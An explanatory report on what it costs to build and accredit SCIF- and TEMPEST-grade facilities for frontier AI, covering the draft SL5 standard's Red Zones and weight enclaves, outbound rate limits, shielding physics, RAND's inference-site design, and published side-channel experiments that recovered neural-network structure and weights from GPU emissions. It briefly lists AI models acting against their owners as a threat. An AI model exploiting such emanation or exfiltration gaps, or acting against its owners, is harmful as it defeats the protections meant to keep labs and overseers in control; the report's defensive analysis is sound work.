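# What it costs and how long it takes to build and accredit secure facilities for frontier AI

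## What are SCIF and TEMPEST standards, and why are they proposed for AI sites?

A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, is a room, building or site that the US government has approved for handling its most restricted intelligence. The rules for building one come from a directive called ICD 705 and its supporting documents. TEMPEST is a related body of standards covering the radio waves and other signals that electronic equipment gives off by accident, from which an eavesdropper may be able to reconstruct the data inside. Government agencies and their contractors have long worked under both. More recently, groups concerned with AI security have proposed that the companies training the most advanced AI models put their computers and some of their researchers in buildings that meet the same standards.

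Whether it is practical to build AI sites to these standards depends largely on money and time. The familiar SCIF is a conference room or a suite of offices, while the largest AI campuses draw around a gigawatt of power. Nobody has published the cost of building a campus that size as a SCIF, so estimates have to start from smaller buildings and what the standards require.

### Model weights and Security Level 5

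An AI model of the kind behind commercial chatbots consists mostly of numbers called weights, which computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Training is the expensive part, but anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model, adapt it to new purposes or train away its safeguards without paying for the original training. The weights can also fit on a portable drive, since one trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes.

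The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) explains why states in particular might go to great lengths to get such a file. It focuses on a lab close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that a model at that stage is more valuable for the research it does inside the lab than for sales to customers, and that it might speed up further progress enough to matter in competition between countries. Rival states would then have strong reasons to steal the model or to stop its owner from using it. The timing of this forecast is open to doubt, but the more modest worry that costly, easily copied files attract capable thieves does not depend on it.

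Security Level 5 (SL5) means protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. The term comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND's researchers identified 38 distinct ways of attacking an AI developer, estimated how feasible each one was, and set out five levels of security for companies to aim for, of which SL5 is the highest. Thiergart and colleagues describe the kind of attack SL5 must withstand as comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion and supported by a state's infrastructure.

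Encryption and careful network design offer only limited protection against an opponent like that. Someone with access to the building can swap a component, copy a drive or plant a listening device, and someone parked outside may be able to pick up the equipment's emissions. These risks explain the interest in physical security. Besides model weights, the draft covers research secrets, the data that goes into a model (which an attacker could poison) and the model's outputs (which an attacker could use to build an imitation).

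### What a secure room consists of

A SCIF has an unbroken perimeter. Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), that perimeter includes the walls, floor, ceiling, doors and windows, and every point where a duct, pipe or conduit passes through. Floors and ceilings have to resist intruders and sound as effectively as the walls do. Builders finish the walls from the structural floor to the structural ceiling, including the parts hidden by raised floors or hanging tiles.

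SCIF walls are mostly built from ordinary construction materials. The suggested standard wall has three layers of ⅝-inch gypsum wallboard on metal or wooden studs, with sound-absorbing fill in the cavity and acoustic sealant along the top and bottom. Where the risk of a break-in is greater, the builder adds half-inch plywood or steel mesh fastened to the studs every six inches. An existing wall of brick, concrete or cinderblock can also serve if it is substantial enough. Vaults need eight inches of reinforced concrete or, where the structure makes that impossible, welded quarter-inch steel plate.

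A SCIF has one primary door, with a lock that meets a federal specification. Any other doors are secondary entrances or emergency exits. For AI sites, Thiergart and colleagues propose adding a mantrap at every entrance, a small chamber with two interlocking doors that prevents anyone from following an authorized person inside.

Each duct or pipe that enters a secure facility makes a hole in its perimeter. Builders have to minimize these holes, seal around them, and fit bars where a duct could admit a person or sound baffles where it could carry a conversation. An office needs a modest number of these openings, but a data hall, the part of a data center that holds the racks of computers, brings in far more power and carries away far more heat, so the rules are probably harder to meet there than in an office of equal size. This is an inference from how the buildings work, not a measured cost.

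Acoustic protection keeps people outside from understanding speech inside. The ratings in common use are Sound Group 3 and the stricter Sound Group 4, and Thiergart and colleagues call for one or the other around their secure areas. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center exempts some storage areas where nobody discusses secrets, and the same reasoning might apply to server halls, where confidential conversations seem unlikely.

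Finally, a SCIF has an intrusion detection system, with sensors at the entry points and motion detectors inside, and a guard force that must respond to an alarm within a set time. Protection outside the SCIF's perimeter, such as a fenced compound with controlled gates or a building with its own access controls and alarms, is called "security in depth". Where it exists, the official with authority to accredit the facility may relax some construction requirements and allow guards up to 15 minutes to respond. Large data centers commonly have fences and guarded gates already, so they may get some credit for security in depth.

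The accrediting official can accept a non-standard method that protects equally well. To exceed the standard, even where the threat is high, the official must request a waiver from the agency head or another senior official whom the head has named. Two SCIFs can both satisfy ICD 705 with quite different walls, alarms and shielding, so a builder cannot work out a price from the specification.

### Open and closed storage

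The requirements also depend on how protected material is stored when the room is empty. Under closed storage, staff lock it in government-approved safes. Under open storage they can leave it out, so the room itself has to be as hard to enter as a safe, or at least well enough guarded. In the summary by Thiergart and colleagues, guards have 15 minutes to respond to an alarm at a closed-storage facility and five at an open-storage one. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center suggests the mesh or plywood wall for open storage without security in depth, meaning outer layers of protection. The standard wall is enough for closed storage and for open storage with security in depth.

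Running servers can't be locked in a safe overnight, so a data hall holding model weights would presumably count as open storage or as a space in continuous operation, a separate category for which the standard wall also suffices. The SL5 draft gives both response times without assigning data halls to either. On a large campus, the five-minute rule could determine how many guard posts the owner needs and where they go.

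### The building and the computers

Accreditation is the formal decision that a finished facility may hold protected information, and it normally comes before anyone sets up classified networks or servers inside. The computers then need a separate authorization before they can process classified information. The official who grants it, sometimes not the one who accredited the building, examines how the systems work and what they connect to.

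For contractors on US defense programs, the second approval is a substantial process in itself. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which authorizes many of their classified systems, took an average of 64 days per authorization, according to minutes from a March 2026 meeting of the government's advisory committee on industrial security (NISPPAC, 2026). Those systems are far smaller than an AI training cluster, so the average is not an estimate of how long a cluster would take.

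### TEMPEST

The currents that switch on and off in a computer's chips, cables and screen produce faint radio waves and disturb the power line that feeds the machine. An eavesdropper with a good enough receiver may be able to recover the information that caused these disturbances. TEMPEST is a set of standards and countermeasures to prevent this, and it also covers other emissions, such as sound and vibration. The countermeasures include distance, shielding, filters on power lines, and keeping wiring that carries secrets apart from other wiring.

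A government specialist, the certified TEMPEST technical authority, reviews the plans for a SCIF and decides whether it needs countermeasures such as shielding. Under the specification from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the specialist orders radio-frequency protection when a SCIF processes information electronically and its signals would still be too strong at the edge of the "inspectable space". This is roughly the zone around the equipment in which eavesdropping is impractical or in which the owner could lawfully find and remove an eavesdropper. A building in the middle of a large guarded site may therefore need much less protection than the same building beside a public street.

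According to In Compliance Magazine, the ICD 705 documents contain no specific performance requirement for shielding, but a separate National Security Agency specification, NSA 94-106, does.

Thiergart and colleagues leave less to case-by-case judgment, calling for radio-frequency shielding and dedicated power conditioning throughout their "Red Zones", the hardened areas that would hold every system with network access to protected information. They also call for shielded racks for the machines that handle protected weights directly. Cost figures from SCIFs that needed no shielding therefore probably understate the cost of a site built to the SL5 draft.

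### The governing documents

Four documents do most of the work, and people in the industry often call the whole set "ICD 705".

*Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a short directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, allows people to process, store, use or discuss sensitive compartmented information (SCI), a type of restricted intelligence, only in an accredited SCIF. It also gives heads of intelligence agencies the power to accredit facilities and grant waivers. An agency needs a waiver to exceed the common requirements as well as to fall short of them, because the directive is partly meant to let agencies use each other's SCIFs.

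The directive is supported by two standards. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICS 705-1* contains the physical and technical standards and requires officials to write a detailed specification and keep it up to date. ICS 705-2 (December 2016) governs accreditation and the sharing of SCIFs between agencies. Architects and builders mostly use the technical specification, which translates the standards into wall drawings, lock models, alarm rules and checklists.

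The current specification appears to be version 1.5.1, of July 2021. That revision dealt with officers from allied countries working inside American SCIFs, so the building rules are essentially those of version 1.5 of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020).

Sources conflict on whether this version still applies. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) described a major update to ICD 705 as already in place, with radio-frequency shielding now compulsory. But at NISPPAC's March 2026 meeting, an industry representative was still waiting for a new ICS 705-1. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) later reported that version 1.5.1 "remains the governing baseline" and that a revision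 was on its way. The property firm has a commercial interest in secure property, but that gives it little reason to play down a new mandate. The old version probably still governed as of mid-2026, but anyone planning a building should expect a stricter one.

### Who wants AI companies to build this way

None of these documents requires a private lab to protect its own models in a SCIF. ICD 705 applies to the US intelligence community and to facilities that its agencies accredit for SCI. A company doing classified intelligence work would need an accredited facility for that work, but its commercial model weights would not become SCI just because they were valuable. No other US law appears to require this kind of construction for a lab's own models.

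The proposals come from outside government. Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI and national security, argued in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that AI data centers were vulnerable to espionage and sabotage by states such as China. Its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, warned that some sites might be impossible to retrofit to the necessary level of security.

The more detailed plan is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026. The task force is a nonprofit project founded in March 2025 and housed at the Institute for Security and Technology. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though the draft states that this does not necessarily imply endorsement.

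The draft borrows some of ICD 705's construction rules but not the government's role in enforcing them. The company's chief security officer or site security manager would approve the building, and the company's own vetting would replace government clearances. A lab could therefore build to SCIF standards without officially having a SCIF. Which of the rules apply would depend on whether the owner is worried only about theft or also about sabotage. The draft adds that AI data centers will probably need further rules.

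The Task Force hopes that by 2028 or 2029 a lab will be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Six months is too short to design and build a secure campus, so construction comes early in the plan, and the lab would have to commit to it well before knowing whether it needed the campus.

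## How much of an AI site would have to sit inside the secure perimeter?

The amount of space inside the secure perimeter is probably the largest influence on what a secure AI site costs. Floors and ceilings count as part of a SCIF's perimeter, so the surface a builder has to protect grows almost as fast as the floor area. A square room 100 feet on each side with a 30-foot ceiling has 10,000 square feet of floor and 32,000 square feet of surface to protect (10,000 each for the floor and ceiling, and 12,000 for the walls). A hall 1,000 feet on each side with the same ceiling height has 1 million square feet of floor and 2.12 million square feet of surface. Its floor is 100 times larger and its surface about 66 times larger, so protecting it should cost somewhat less per square foot of floor, but not dramatically less. This comparison is based on geometry, not cost records. The cost of alarms,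 sealed openings and site supervision also rises with size, though not at the same rate.

An owner therefore has to decide what goes inside the secure perimeter before a price per square foot is much use. The draft SL5 standard would put a lot inside it.

### The draft standard's zones

Thiergart and colleagues base the building's layout on its network. All work on protected models takes place on an "SL5 Network" with no connection to the internet or any other outside network, and every machine and terminal on it has to be in a Red Zone. A Black Zone is space with no network path to protected information. The two zones can share a building, so a hardened data hall could stand next to an ordinary reception area.

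The rule covers every site with access to the network, however far it is from the data hall. In the draft's example, a lab's research office in San Francisco would have to meet the same rules as the data center if its terminals could reach the SL5 Network. Each encrypted link between the sites would need at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. The office could have no windows unless safety codes required them, and no wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video calls.

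Such an office could be awkward to staff. Only people at the highest of the draft's five private vetting levels may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. The draft describes that level as being for custodians of model weights. Under a literal reading, a lab would have to vet its ordinary researchers as custodians or have a custodian escort them while they worked. A later version will presumably fix this. For now, it is hard to estimate how many people would work in secure offices, and so how large the offices would need to be.

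The SL5 Network contains the Weight Enclaves, isolated subnetworks for machines that work directly with the weights of "covered" models, meaning those the lab considers capable enough to need SL5. Training, fine-tuning, inference (running a finished model) and research that inspects a model's internal workings all happen there. Only tested and signed code may run there, and nobody may write code interactively. Experiments that AI models design and run themselves take place elsewhere on the SL5 Network, in confined environments. These environments are still in a Red Zone, so the computers used for research also count towards the enclosed area.

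Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. The draft sets no figure, but at a hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second, copying out the two-terabyte model from the previous section would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. The same limit would allow roughly 250,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per second, at four bytes per token. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the weights being far larger than the outputs the lab needs.

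Each Weight Enclave has to be in a single physical facility. A lab can have enclaves at several facilities but can't network them directly, and any transfer too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This could rule out training one model across distant sites. The draft suggests one speculative workaround, in which each site separately runs a form of training called reinforcement learning and the sites exchange updates once a day on physical media. If that proves impractical, a lab will need one large secure site for its training cluster, rather than secure rooms at several existing data centers.

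The size of the secure area depends partly on what "facility" means. The draft has rules for sending enclave traffic between buildings through hardened, alarmed conduit, which suggests that a facility can include several buildings. If a later version limited an enclave to one building, the size of the largest building would limit the size of a training run.

The lab has some control over how many of its clusters need this treatment, because it decides which models are covered. A lab with ten clusters might train its most capable model in one and use the rest for weaker models. But the SL5 Network can't serve customers over the internet, so a lab that wanted to sell ordinary online access to a covered model would need a copy of the weights outside the network, without the network's protection.

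### Weights, secrets and sabotage

Under the draft, the ICD 705 rules that apply depend on which threats the owner wants to guard against. The narrower list of threats includes only theft of model weights and cryptographic keys, while a broader one adds theft of research secrets, sabotage, and AI models that act against their owners. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify which rules go with which list, but we can make a reasonable guess.

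A data hall that only had to protect weights would have little use for soundproofing, because a trillion numbers are too much data to steal by listening through a wall. But a typical 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, and even a very faint signal could leak that much quickly. So the narrower list probably still needs to include protection against emanations around any machine that handles keys, however well the outbound limit protects the weights.

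Protecting research secrets means extending the secure perimeter to the people who know them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes these secrets as spread across code, documents, conversations and the minds of staff, whereas weights can stay on a few central servers. In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, gave the example of a secret only a couple of lines of code long. Overhearing a meeting about such a short secret may be as damaging as stealing a drive, so soundproofing, which seemed pointless in a data hall, becomes useful in an office. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include isolated, compartmented facilities with emanation shielding in the top two of their five levels of protection for research secrets.

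It is less clear how much those facilities would achieve on their own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of obtaining research secrets, and the experts they consulted rated human intelligence and weaknesses in staffing and procedures as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level of capability. A secure office can defeat a hidden microphone or a camera pointed at a screen, but it can't do much about a researcher who accepts a bribe or says too much at a conference. An owner facing a top-tier state would probably still want the secure office, but would also need to control travel, contacts and access to information.

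A lab might also decide to protect its weights more heavily than its secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 on weights and level 2 on secrets because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. That company could build hardened data halls and keep ordinary offices, provided the offices had no direct access to the protected network. This would save money but make its researchers' work much more cumbersome.

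Protecting against sabotage would extend the perimeter to the power and cooling equipment as well. Thiergart argued in her talk that a lab automating its research might never recover from a setback of days or weeks, though she admitted that the time scale was a guess. The draft standard also lists availability among its objectives, alongside secrecy and integrity, and a cluster becomes unavailable if it loses cooling. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) says these sites are attractive targets because they concentrate value, in infrastructure investment as well as data.

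### Racks, rooms or buildings

Even if an owner settles the list of threats, the draft doesn't specify how isolated a Weight Enclave must be from the rest of the SL5 Network. Thiergart and colleagues list isolation by rack, room or building as possibilities but don't choose among them.

Isolation by rack would add the least construction. The protected machines could share a hall with other SL5 equipment and rely on the shielded racks that the draft already requires. Isolation by room would require separate walls and doors for the enclave inside a Red Zone, and the designer would have to fix the boundary early because it is difficult to move a hardened wall around running computers. Isolation by building could mean a separate structure with its own entrances, and perhaps its own electrical and cooling systems.

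The choice may matter less for a large training site. If nearly every machine in a building handles protected weights, the whole building is already effectively an enclave. Isolation by building would be more expensive for a lab that runs experiments and ordinary research software next to machines that hold weights, because the lab would have to move them into separate buildings.

The draft also leaves open how separate Red Zones should isolate their power, cooling and fire suppression from one another. Large data centers save money by sharing such equipment, so a strict rule could require duplicates without increasing the secure floor area. Some answers may come from prototypes of mock SL5 data centers, which the SL5 team is building in coordination with frontier labs, according to an undated staff profile published by MATS, an AI safety research program.

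### Three places to draw the line

An owner could put the perimeter around the whole campus, around the data halls and research offices, or around a small enclave. Suppose a campus has 3 million square feet of buildings: 2 million of data halls, 200,000 of research offices, and 800,000 of support space such as electrical rooms, indoor cooling plant and warehouses. Suppose also that the security premium, the extra cost over ordinary commercial construction, is $100 per square foot. These figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy, and the $100 is only a unit for comparing the three options.

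| Perimeter | Inside | Outside | Secure floor area | Cost at $100 per square foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole campus | Every building | Outdoor generators, chillers and substations in fenced yards; power lines and water supply beyond the site | 3,000,000 sq ft | $300 million |
| Data halls and research offices | All computers and terminals with access to protected information | Generators, chillers, substations, warehouses and ordinary offices | 2,200,000 sq ft | $220 million |
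| Small enclave | Stored weights, keys and some servers for running a finished model | Power and cooling plant, most computers, all research offices | 20,000 sq ft | $2 million |

Enclosing every building in this example adds $80 million, or 36 percent, to the $220 million cost of enclosing only the halls and offices. The owner seems to get little for that money. SCIF construction mainly keeps information in, and a cooling plant holds very little. The plant needs protection from damage, and fences, guards and spare machines would usually do more for that than soundproof walls. Bringing the plant inside a Red Zone would also mean escorting or fully vetting its maintenance crews. The grid connection would still run for miles outside the fence, where a determined saboteur could attack it. A guarded compound around the whole campus makes more sense than a campus-sized SCIF, and it counts as security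 in depth.

The perimeter around halls and offices comes closest to the SL5 draft. Its main weakness is that it leaves equipment such as the chillers outside. Someone could stop a training run by disabling them, without going near a server. The power lines could also carry signals out of the building unless the owner conditioned the supply where it crossed the perimeter. Operators often want the software that controls power and cooling to take readings directly from the computer racks. The draft doesn't discuss control rooms, but by the wording of its network rule, the control room would have to be in the Red Zone if that connection gave the control system a path to protected information. A designer could avoid this by removing the connection or making it one-way.

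A small enclave is more than 100 times cheaper, but only because it leaves out training. While a large model trains, every chip in the cluster holds some or all of its weights, so the Weight Enclave for a training cluster has to cover most of the data hall. A small enclave suits a lab that wants to store weights safely or run a finished model for a limited number of users. It doesn't protect research code, training data or copies of the weights kept elsewhere. It also falls short of the SL5 draft, which places the rest of the network in Red Zones too.

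A lab that trains its own models may have no cheap middle option. Leaving the support buildings outside the secure perimeter saves about a quarter of the premium in the example, and a much smaller perimeter would have to exclude data halls. The fractions depend on the assumed floor plan, but data halls would take up most of the secure area at most training sites.

Better hardware could eventually shrink the hardened area. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked areas of security work by importance. Confidential computing, which protects data inside the chip while the chip works on it, came fourth, and a tamper-proof "secure weight module" came eighth. If such a module worked at the scale of a training cluster, some of the protection could move from the building into the equipment. Builders can't rely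 on that yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host processor, and that the threat models for commercial products exclude physical attacks, which the walls are there to stop.

### RAND's design for a secure inference site

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built facilities that would do no training. They would protect trained models at SL5 while letting approved users run them.

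The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, so that an attacker who gets into one doesn't automatically reach the rest. Data moves between parts through data diodes, which are one-way hardware links. A simple diode has a light source at one end of a fiber and a detector at the other, with nothing to send a signal back. Diodes can't isolate the system completely, because a model that answers questions needs a path for questions to enter and another for answers to leave. But each path is simpler to control than an ordinary network connection. The designers also want mathematical proof that the rules for passing data between parts work as specified. Such proofs are feasible only for fairly simple systems, which is one reason to include as few features as possible.

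These choices make the site less useful because its software is fixed, its connections are limited and few people may enter. RAND accepts that this restricts general use and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides, illustrates the compromises through an exercise in designing an AI data center to withstand a state attacker. Comer works at RAND, though the slides don't identify this design as the published one. The designers chose a system that could tolerate delays and run intermittently. It had no networking, used custom equipment for a single purpose, restricted what could physically enter and kept very few people on site. They came to see the data center as a kind of factory, and concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose facility had "limited upside". A building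 like theirs would need fewer doors and offices than an ordinary data center of the same size, but the cost of custom equipment could easily use up the savings.

RAND claims that such sites "can be implemented today using proven technologies". This is believable for the components, since data diodes and mathematical verification are already used in high-security systems. But the sites still need detailed design and prototyping, which RAND urges organizations to begin in the same summary. That work has to come before anyone can give a firm price, and the summary doesn't estimate a site's cost or construction time.

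### Whether inference alone would be enough

If a lab trains a model in an ordinary data center, an attacker could copy the weights there, perhaps months before they reach an inference site. Moving the weights somewhere safer helps prevent later theft, provided the lab also destroys or protects its other copies.

Research is a poor fit too. Researchers change their software constantly, which a site with fixed software wouldn't allow. Large training runs need thousands of chips exchanging data without interruption, so a site that runs intermittently with no networking would suit them badly. In 2025 Thiergart listed whether even inference could continue at SL5 as an open question. RAND's proposal suggests that it could, for users willing to accept the restrictions, but doesn't suggest the same for training.

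A lab whose AI models do much of its research could compromise by having its most capable model produce only high-level plans for experiments, which weaker models elsewhere on the SL5 Network would carry out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest this as one way to reduce the data that leaves an enclave. The strongest model could then stay in a fairly small secure space, but the methods and results would accumulate on the larger research cluster. To protect them, the lab would have to secure that cluster and the offices connected to it, which would eliminate most of the saving in floor area. The lab couldn't easily avoid the separate offices by moving everyone to the data center, because Thiergart thought it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert.

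Inference sites look more useful as a first stage. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Sella Nevo for the Institute for Progress, proposes that the US government use them this way. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, would begin with a feasibility study of an SL5 data center, including a review of existing government and commercial sites that might be converted. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would then back small pilot facilities that could run models but not carry out pretraining, the initial and most computationally demanding stage of training. Besides testing designs and training staff, the pilots could handle sensitive government work and provide emergency protection for a model whose importance became clear only after training.

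If the pilots succeeded, full-scale sites would follow, owned by the government and run through partnerships similar to those at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo expects this stage to require "tens of billions" in funding, but he doesn't divide the sum between computers, power, ordinary construction and security. We therefore can't treat it as an estimate of the added cost of security, because a large AI campus needs expensive chips and power equipment even without extra security.

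## Does an AI data hall need emanation shielding, and what does it involve?

Emanation shielding ranges from a layer of foil inside the walls to a sealed metal box around the whole room. The choice matters more for a data hall than for an office because the hall has many power lines and coolant pipes that must pass through the metal. The public evidence is good for shielding the machines that handle cryptographic keys but weaker for sealing an entire hall in the middle of a large guarded site, although some relevant evidence is classified.

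### How signals escape and fade

A working chip gives off magnetic fields and radio waves. The magnetic fields near a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing, closely follow its activity. But they fade so fast that an eavesdropper has to put a sensor within millimeters of the GPU's power line, according to *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Radio waves travel much farther and pass through walls, though they are faint and noisy by the time they reach a distant receiver. Parts such as the memory clock and voltage regulators emit them continuously, and the waves' strength varies as the chip reads from and writes to memory.

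Signals can also leave the room along metal, most obviously power lines. A water pipe or air duct near the equipment can pick up a signal and carry it out too.

Engineers measure how much a signal weakens, its attenuation, in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB divides the signal's power by ten, so 20 dB divides it by 100 and 100 dB divides it by 10 billion. When a signal crosses two barriers in a row, their attenuations in decibels roughly add up.

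Distance alone can't match a good shield. In open air, a radio wave loses 20 dB each time the distance grows tenfold, so a loss of 100 dB would mean moving the eavesdropper from one meter away to 100 kilometers. The attack by Xiao and colleagues worked at up to 6 meters. A receiver at a fence 300 meters from the equipment would pick up 2,500 times less power than one at 6 meters, a loss of 34 dB. Walls would weaken the signal further, while a large directional antenna could recover some of the loss.

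### Distance, wiring and foil

Distance is the obvious protection to start with, since a large campus already has it. In TEMPEST zoning, specialists estimate how much a signal would weaken between each room and the nearest place where an eavesdropper could operate, then decide what equipment and protection the room needs.

The distance only counts if the owner controls everyone within it. Xiao and colleagues imagine an attacker who poses as maintenance staff and walks down an office corridor with a receiver in a backpack. The draft SL5 standard allows a data hall to share a building with a reception area, so a visitor could be within 6 meters of a rack. An owner who wants credit for a 300-meter setback would have to keep such areas well away from the hall or search the people who use them.

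Inside the building, installers separate "red" wiring from "black". *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)* (Lynch and Heup, 2024), a briefing for the US Navy's construction command, defines red cables and equipment as those that handle unencrypted national security information. Black ones carry only unclassified or encrypted information. If the two run side by side, the black cable can pick up a signal from the red one and carry it outside. Optical fiber helps because it carries light instead of current. Power lines need filters that let the ordinary supply through and block faster variations that might reveal data.

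If these measures aren't enough, the next step is to put metal in the walls. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, from In Compliance Magazine, describes the method in the ICD 705 specification, in which builders put foil between two layers of wallboard and fold it 6 to 8 inches along the floor and ceiling. The screws for the second layer go through the foil, and most utilities pass through untreated. The foil product named in the specification can't provide 100 dB of attenuation above 1.5 gigahertz (1.5 billion cycles per second), even as a small sample in ideal conditions. Foil reduces the signal, but the design often relies on distance to weaken it further.

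A full shield has metal on all six sides, special doors, and filters or other treatment at every opening. In Compliance Magazine says project documents often cite the two approaches as if they were interchangeable. Most general contractors know little about radio shielding, so the mistake can go unnoticed until it is expensive to fix.

### What NSA 94-106 demands

The US specification for full shielding is the NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), usually known as NSA 94-106. It covers frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, an upper limit above the frequencies of household Wi-Fi. The required attenuation varies across that range and reaches 100 dB at 10 gigahertz.

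Low-frequency magnetic fields are harder to block than radio waves. ETS-Lindgren's *Shielding Model Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026), a datasheet for a room sold for NSA 94-106 work, lists 20 dB of attenuation against magnetic fields at 1 kilohertz and 100 dB at 100 kilohertz. It lists 110 dB against radio waves between 30 megahertz and 1 gigahertz. These figures describe one manufacturer's product, and the NSA minimums may differ.

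Every line that enters the enclosure needs an isolation device, and the power isolation system must provide at least 100 dB across the full frequency range. The enclosure must keep its performance for five years without anyone retightening its bolts or doing other major maintenance.

Testers check the shielding by putting a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other. They measure magnetic fields at four frequencies, electric fields at five and radio waves at four. They test around the whole door frame and at ducts, filters, accessible joints and other openings, and at least once for every 180 square feet of surface, including the floor and ceiling. The lowest reading becomes the enclosure's official attenuation, so one badly fitted door can make the whole room fail.

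This procedure suits rooms better than AI data halls. The 1,000-foot-square hall from the previous section has 2.12 million square feet of surface. At one test per 180 square feet, it would need about 11,800 test areas. Taking all 13 measurements in each would mean about 153,000 readings, not counting the doors and pipes. According to a shielding test method in the catalog of ANSI, the US standards organization, that method's full procedure may take several days for a single room-size enclosure. The estimate of 153,000 readings is calculated from the wording of the NSA specification, not from a real test. The agency might accept a smaller sample for a very large building, but somebody would have to negotiate that before construction.

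### Power and cooling through a metal wall

The amount of power and heat crossing the shield is a harder problem than the size of the hall. A hypothetical 100-megawatt hall would use about a tenth of the power of a gigawatt campus.

A 100-megawatt three-phase supply at 480 volts, a common voltage in American buildings, needs about 120,000 amps in each phase, all of which would have to pass through filters at the shield. NSA 94-106 allows a voltage drop of up to 2 percent across a power filter. If the whole drop came from electrical resistance, the filters would turn up to 2 megawatts into heat. Bringing the power in at 13,800 volts would cut the current to about 4,200 amps, provided suitable filters existed at that voltage. The transformers would then have to go inside the shield, and their maintenance crews would need access to the secure area. Busbars, the metal bars that distribute current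 inside a hall, raise the same difficulty wherever they cross the shield.

Cooling is awkward because openings that let air through the shield can also let radio waves out. Builders of shielded rooms therefore pass the air through a waveguide vent, a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes. A tube blocks radio waves if its bore is less than about 0.59 of their wavelength, so each one has to be narrower than about 1.8 centimeters to block waves at 10 gigahertz.

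Water makes this worse because radio waves of around 1 gigahertz are about nine times shorter in water than in air. A 10-centimeter pipe that would block a 1-gigahertz signal when empty could let it through when full of water. A water-filled pipe would need an inner diameter under 2 centimeters to block the signal by width alone. Removing 100 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius takes about 2.4 cubic meters of water per second. At 2.4 meters per second, that flow would require more than 3,000 such pipes in each direction.

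This calculation uses textbook physics and invented dimensions, and designers have other options. Water absorbs some of the signal, especially at higher frequencies, so a long run of metal pipe might be enough. A designer might also build a metal heat exchanger into the shield to carry heat across the boundary without letting water through. Either approach would need testing at full scale.

Coolant pipes could also break the grounding rule. NSA 94-106 allows one ground connection between the shield and the building, and with that connection removed, the resistance between them must be at least 10 million ohms. A metal pipe touching both would make the shield fail this test. A plastic section in the pipe might not help much, because ordinary coolant conducts electricity. The owner might have to run the test before filling the pipes, or ask for an exception.

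Optical fibers are the easiest to bring through the shield because they are thin and need no metal. They still pass through a treated opening, and installers have to keep metal-armored cables from bridging the shield.

Shielding individual racks avoids enclosing the hall but creates many more openings. Suppose the smaller room from the previous section, 100 feet on each side, holds 200 racks, each 2 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 7.5 feet high. Shielding the racks would mean covering about 21,000 square feet of surface, compared with 32,000 for the room, but would require 200 doors and 200 sets of filters and coolant connections. Technicians would open those doors routinely, which wears the seals. Rack shielding seems best suited to a small number of especially sensitive machines.

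Shielded computer rooms already exist, and ETS-Lindgren lists them among the uses of its product. But an enclosure that rates highly when empty may shield less well after workers have installed thousands of pipes and cables. The US military's guide specification for welded enclosures, NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), lists a final in-service test in addition to tests of the welds and seams. An AI hall would probably need the same tests.

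### What researchers have recovered from AI chips

Published experiments show that the leakage is real, but they tested systems far smaller than a training cluster. An early paper, *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues), inferred a network's structure from a GPU's magnetic emissions. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) went further and extracted weights from the specialized circuits that AI software relies on most.

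| Experiment | What it recovered | Hardware | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | Structure of a neural network | GPU | Sensor at the power cable |
| Xiao and colleagues | Number, types and settings of a network's layers | Five models of consumer GPU | Up to 6 meters, including through walls |
| Horvath and colleagues, close range | Weights from a two-layer image network | Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer | Probe at the chip |
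| Horvath and colleagues, long range | Exploratory evidence of leakage from a language model | Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer GPU | 1 meter, through glass |

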